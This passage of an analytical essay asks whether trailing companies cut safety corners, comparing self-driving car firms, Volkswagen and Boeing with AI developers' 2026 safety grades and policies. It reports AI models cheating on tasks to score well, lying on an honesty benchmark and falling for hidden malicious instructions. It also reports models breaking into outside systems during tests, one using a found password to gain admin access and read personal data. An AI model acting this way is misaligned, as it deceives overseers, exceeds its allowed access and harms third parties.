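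They accept that companies in many industries, including mining and steamboats, have competed by neglecting safety, and they don't claim that customers alone will discipline careless developers. In their view, companies neglect safety when other people bear the consequences of accidents, and stop when regulators make the companies bear them. Much of this pressure on self-driving car companies came from the threat of losing a licence. They contrast cars with social media, where it's hard to prove that a company's product caused a particular harm, and where market pressure has been much less effective.

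Their explanation fits Cruise better than Uber. By their account, losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. That means Cruise wasn't far behind when it was expanding aggressively, so it is a better example of a close rival taking risks than of a distant one. Uber was already far behind before Herzberg's death, so the crash can't have caused the original gap.

Better technology could also explain both Waymo's safety and its success. A car that can go thousands of miles without help is less likely to hit someone and closer to being a product. Waymo might therefore have led even if all four companies had been equally cautious. Robotaxis also cost so much to develop that GM might have given up on Cruise even without the accident.

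#### Volkswagen and Boeing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone, disagree that reckless companies tend to lose. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "corner-cutting is often competitive." Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. A flaw in the flight controls of Boeing's 737 MAX, which managers had known about and played down, caused two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Both companies paid heavily but are still among the largest companies in their industries.

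They attribute the Volkswagen and Boeing scandals to pressure to get strong products to market sooner and more cheaply than competitors. Both companies were already among the largest in their industries, so a company doesn't have to be trailing to face this pressure.

Volkswagen and Boeing survived, but that doesn't prove that cutting corners helped them. They were large enough to absorb penalties that would have ruined a smaller company, and they might have been stronger if they had behaved better. Their survival shows that carelessness isn't always fatal to a company, but two examples aren't enough to tell how often it helps.

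Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different levels of a company. Uber lost its self-driving unit but its ride-hailing business survived, and GM closed Cruise but went on selling cars. At the level of the parent company, the self-driving cases look rather like Volkswagen and Boeing. An engineer deciding whether to disable a brake may worry about the unit's survival, but the people who set the unit's budget and deadlines may have much less to lose.

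Volkswagen also cheated for about seven years before it was caught. If a company earns $100 million a year by cutting a corner and has a one in ten chance of being caught each year, it will earn about $1 billion on average before it is caught. A fine would have to exceed that to make cutting the corner unprofitable. A fatal car crash is much harder to hide than a rigged emissions test, so companies developing self-driving cars can expect punishment sooner.

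#### Waymo and its rivals in 2026

Waymo has the best safety results of any driverless service so far, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. Even so, in June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving after problems with several cars. Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin and other parts of Texas, and Amazon's Zoox operates in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco.

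Of Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, only Waymo publishes data detailed enough for a fair comparison with human drivers. Outsiders therefore can't properly check whether Tesla's or Zoox's cars are more dangerous than Waymo's, and customers can't easily choose the safest service. If Tesla catches up with Waymo without publishing better data, we will learn little from its success about whether the market rewards safety.

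#### When the first accident is too big

After the Tempe crash killed one person, Uber stopped its tests, fixed several of the faults and returned to the road more carefully. Punishing a company after an accident can protect potential future victims, but taking away its licence achieves very little if its first serious accident kills a million people.

The prospect of punishment could still prevent a first accident if managers take it seriously enough. A fatal crash was an obvious danger to Uber's programme, and its managers had received warnings, but they kept sending drivers out alone. The incentive to prevent accidents is even weaker when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets, as Shavell showed.

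Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a sufficiently powerful company with a poor attitude to accidents "might take down civilization with it" before going out of business. They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accidents, and would rather prevent any one company's AI from becoming so important. That would limit the damage from a single failure, but the market's record with self-driving cars gives no reason to expect competition to prevent such concentration.

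## What frontier AI developers have done when behind

Uber was clearly far behind Waymo, but frontier AI developers are harder to rank. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has kept the lead for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and freely downloadable models are only about four months behind. A developer can also lead on capability while trailing in sales. So when a company seems to have cut a corner, one has to check whether it was behind at the time, and by which measure.

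### Who is ahead and who is short of money

In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had the strongest models. According to *AI #195*, an issue of Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index that combines many tests and trailed it by three points on another. Google was close to both. Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were generally further back.

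Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that cost it no cash, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). The operating loss was $693 million, about 4 percent of revenue. But its cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion and it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Unlike the Bhopal plant's losses, Anthropic's came while it was growing, with revenue fourteen times as high as a year earlier.

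A rich company may still be unable to afford a long delay. Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes whatever happens to its sales. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate, according to Yeni Şafak, or about six years at the rate of July to September. More than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released nothing for half a year, its bills would stay the same while customers compared its old models with its rivals' new ones.

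OpenAI plans to delay its own listing until 2027, so outsiders know less about its finances. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion by the end of 2029. If that was roughly right, OpenAI has been burning cash while at or near the front of the industry.

xAI, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, trails on models but has a very large customer. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's own monthly revenue in the third quarter. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits. Mistral and DeepSeek are smaller, and a shortage of cash is more plausible there, but outsiders know little about their finances.

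### How the developers compare on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies a survey, which xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

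| Developer | Position in 2026 | System card or similar report | Safety framework | Outside testing before release | Grade, winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Joint leader | Yes | Mostly implemented, it says | Yes | C+ → C+ |
| OpenAI | Joint leader | Yes | Partly implemented, it says | Yes | C+ → C |
| Google | Close behind | Yes, but sometimes late | Fully implemented, it says | Yes | C → C |
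| Meta | Further behind, rich parent | Yes, for Muse Spark | Mostly implemented, it says | Yes | D → D+ |
| xAI | Further behind, rich parent | Late for Grok 4 | Published in 2025 | No survey answer | D → F |
| DeepSeek | Further behind, open models | Unclear | None | No survey answer | D → F |
| Mistral | Further behind, open models | Unclear | No full framework | No survey answer | F (new entry) |

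The three leading developers have the three best grades, which fits the idea that companies neglect safety when they fall behind. But some small differences in score look larger as letter grades. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and xAI's 0.65 was 0.05 short of a D-.

Many of the marks are also for openness rather than caution, so a careful company that disclosed little would score badly. Ten of the 37 indicators cover information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised.

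Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach, because it develops models that anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already copied. But that makes testing before release more important, and Mistral got an F for risk assessment too.

In December 2026, the AI safety startup Gray Swan measured how often models cheated when they could get a good score without really doing the task, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ranking changed when Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in text that the models had to read. Google's two best models resisted most often, and a model from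 Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world, did worst, failing 94.3 percent of the time.

These results partly favour the leaders, but Google was near the bottom of one test and at the top of the other. Flash is cheaper than Google's flagship model, so capability may explain some of the difference. Nvidia's wealth clearly didn't help its model.

### How little developers disclose about safety staff and budgets

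The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, which was more than ten. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas but gave no headcount. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people.

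Safety budgets are just as unclear. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit foundation had promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. But the foundation also funds health research, and its grants don't show what OpenAI spends on testing its own models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that total doesn't show how much went to safety work. One percent would be about $90 million, and 10 percent would be nearly $900 million.

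Without such figures, outsiders can't check whether a developer that fell behind moved people or computing power from safety work to catching up. Researchers who studied airlines and factories at least had accident records and company accounts to compare.

Testing time is slightly easier to observe. Two of the companies that answered the survey said the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also said that outside testers finished only after many of its own teams had started using the model. Testing on this schedule protects customers, but it doesn't guard against a model that misbehaves inside the company.

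### Missing and late safety reports

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and didn't publish one until August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. xAI was far behind OpenAI in customers at the time. On capability, however, Grok 4 was at or near the top of several benchmarks, so xAI had just caught up.

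Perhaps xAI's managers thought a system card didn't matter, or they didn't want people to see the test results. A shortage of money doesn't explain the missing card, because writing up tests costs very little compared with training a model. Pressure to release quickly is a weak explanation too, because if xAI had already run the tests, publishing the results would have delayed the release by days at most.

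That August xAI published a safety framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, writes Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it works by itself, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. (Gallagher calls this its honesty rate, but it must be the rate of lying if it was just below the limit.)

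xAI was a latecomer to coding tools, so it may well have been in a hurry. But no insiders have described the decision, as Uber's employees did after the Tempe crash, and xAI's stated reason has nothing to do with rivals.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first version was experimental. The model immediately ranked first on a popular leaderboard, though far more people used ChatGPT than Google's chatbot.

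A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google had promised in its framework to run new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that people had been using a new model all week while Google cited the old model's evaluation.

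If she is right, Google gained only a week. It also had plenty of money and was competing for first place. In both episodes, the developer looks more like a close rival hurrying to get ahead than a company in trouble.

### Shorter tests and disputed safeguards at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for serious dangers, where they once had months. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That could be true, since computers can run thousands of tests overnight, but one tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

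OpenAI had more users than any of its rivals in April 2025, but its lead had narrowed because DeepSeek and Google had both released strong models in the previous three months. The race models explain hurrying at that point better than a shortage of money does.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, its framework then required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act alone for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another outside critic, both found the wording clear.

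OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic for customers who write software, so it had a reason to release the model quickly. That commercial motive could plausibly explain its loose reading of the rule, but OpenAI may also have sincerely thought the rule was badly written.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Two developers' safety policies include provisions about competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

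OpenAI reasons that holding back a dangerous model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already on the market. This is true of some dangers, such as weapon-making instructions, where OpenAI's model prevents little by refusing to explain what a rival's model will. The reasoning works badly for accidents, because a second uncontrolled model adds another hazard. The clause could also spread carelessness. If one trailing developer releases a model without safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, and a third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI as grounds for doing the same.

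In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its original promise to pause development if a model became dangerous before the company had adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gave competition as its reason, with its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, arguing that it put staff under great pressure to conclude that the models weren't dangerous, because a dangerous result would have triggered a ruinous slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think they gave in, but his argument is serious, because a strict rule can do harm if it makes people afraid of what their tests will find.

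Anthropic wasn't far behind anyone in February 2026. Its models were among the best and its sales were growing very quickly, but it didn't have a comfortable lead. At most one developer can have a significant lead at any time, so if every developer adopted the same policy, at most one would pause, and none would in a close race.

Anthropic first made the promise in 2023, when it was much smaller than OpenAI and behind it, and dropped the promise after reaching the front. This is also evidence against the idea that companies are careless when they are behind. The most likely explanation is that the promise was easy to keep in 2023, when no model was close to the dangerous thresholds, and hard to keep in 2026.

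Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that developers depend on investors and computing suppliers, who won't tolerate safety promises that reduce profits. Anthropic's investors have less formal control than this argument implies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and the law requires the board to balance profit against the public benefit. The founders could accept lower profits for safety, but Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power.

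The retreat went beyond these two companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause. That list includes the leaders, so being behind can't be the whole explanation.

### Accidents and pauses at the leading developers

The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that four Anthropic models got into outside computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed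 settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to escape human oversight, and that a testing partner had left internet access on against instructions.

These incidents don't prove that the leaders are less careful. Their models are the most capable, so a mistake in containing one does more harm. They also report more. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors, while a developer that never checked its logs would have nothing to report. Still, being ahead didn't give either company enough time or care to prevent the incidents. Anthropic warns in its filing that new models may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

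Both companies also slowed down. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft, and warned investors that such delays could put it behind competitors. A month is about a quarter of the gap between closed and open models, so the delay was a real sacrifice. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to wait, because thieves who copied its model would have taken its most valuable asset.

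Anthropic's position got worse in the summer of 2026. Its quarterly growth fell from 145 to 45 percent, and Mowshowitz writes that its models went through a rough patch compared with its rivals'. That autumn it promised to admit outside evaluators, whereas one might expect it to have cut safety if trailing made companies do so. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing AI development in December and described steps the company had taken alone.

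This is only weak evidence against the theory. The incidents had put Anthropic under outside pressure at the same time, and letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors, so its managers know that caution may cause the company to lose its position.

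Meta may be the better counterexample. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta was trying to catch up, and the theory predicts that a company in that position will hurry. But the evidence is Zuckerberg's own word, and a company with a disappointing model might also prefer to call the delay a safety measure.

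The leading companies were cautious partly because the US government required it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI then limited the first version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government wanted time to assess it. Officials pay most attention to the most capable models, so a trailing developer could look less careful only because nobody had ordered it to wait.

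### Position, size, leadership and country

The leading companies have better grades than those behind them, but they also differ in other ways. Comparing a few pairs of companies helps separate the causes.

Alibaba is much larger than Z.ai, but their scores on the safety index were almost identical, at 0.87 and 0.88. Both are Chinese companies that trail the American leaders, and neither has published a safety framework. Alibaba's size does not seem to have improved its safety practices, at least those visible to outsiders.

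Meta and xAI are both American, have rich parent companies and trail the leaders, yet Meta scored 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Meta's grade had risen since winter, while xAI's had fallen. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, while Meta named its teams and the outside organisations that had tested its model. Position and wealth can't explain the gap, so the attitudes of the people in charge probably matter a good deal. But the institute also criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from disparaging the company.

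Attitudes may also explain part of the leaders' advantage. Anthropic says it started as a safety research lab, so its founders cared about safety before they had a lead to protect. Its high grade therefore isn't good evidence that leading makes a company careful.

A company's home country only partly explains its grade. Mistral has the lowest score of the nine companies, although it is based in the European Union, which regulates AI more strictly than the United States. American developers' grades range from the best to an F. The institute thinks the grades of the Chinese companies without frameworks largely reflect China's rules rather than any leadership by the companies themselves.

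None of these comparisons isolates the effect of trailing. With nine companies that differ in several ways, even a strong effect would be hard to see. The episodes are more informative, and in most of them the company was level with its rivals or just ahead. Of the developers involved, only xAI was clearly behind in sales and still trying to establish itself, and its conduct looks at least as much like indifference as haste.

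### Whether the rules require adequate resources

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring adequate safety resources. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for serious risks appropriate staff, money and computing power. The chapter sets no minimum, so each company largely decides what is appropriate. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta's grade still rose afterwards, and Mistral came last despite having signed.

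California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but leave the contents mostly to the companies. Gallagher writes that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second framework to satisfy the law. It defines levels of risk but doesn't commit the company to any particular response. Anthropic's stricter Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so the company broke no law when it dropped its promise to pause a few weeks later.

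The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes between July and September 2026. A developer that gained a day on its rivals by breaking its own framework would gain far more than it lost, unless the violation also damaged its reputation or led to lawsuits.

Some people think vague rules are an advantage. Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, argues that the technology is changing too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. A rule that fixed safety's share of the budget would be easy to game. If a law required 10 percent of computing power for safety, a company could count work on making its chatbot more polite toward that share. Ten percent might also be far too little for a model that can attack computer networks and more than enough for one that sorts photographs.

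A minimum testing period would be harder to fake, because outside testers know when they got access to a model and the release date is public. It would also protect time for testing, the resource that a close race reduces most, and a trailing developer would have to wait as long as the leader.
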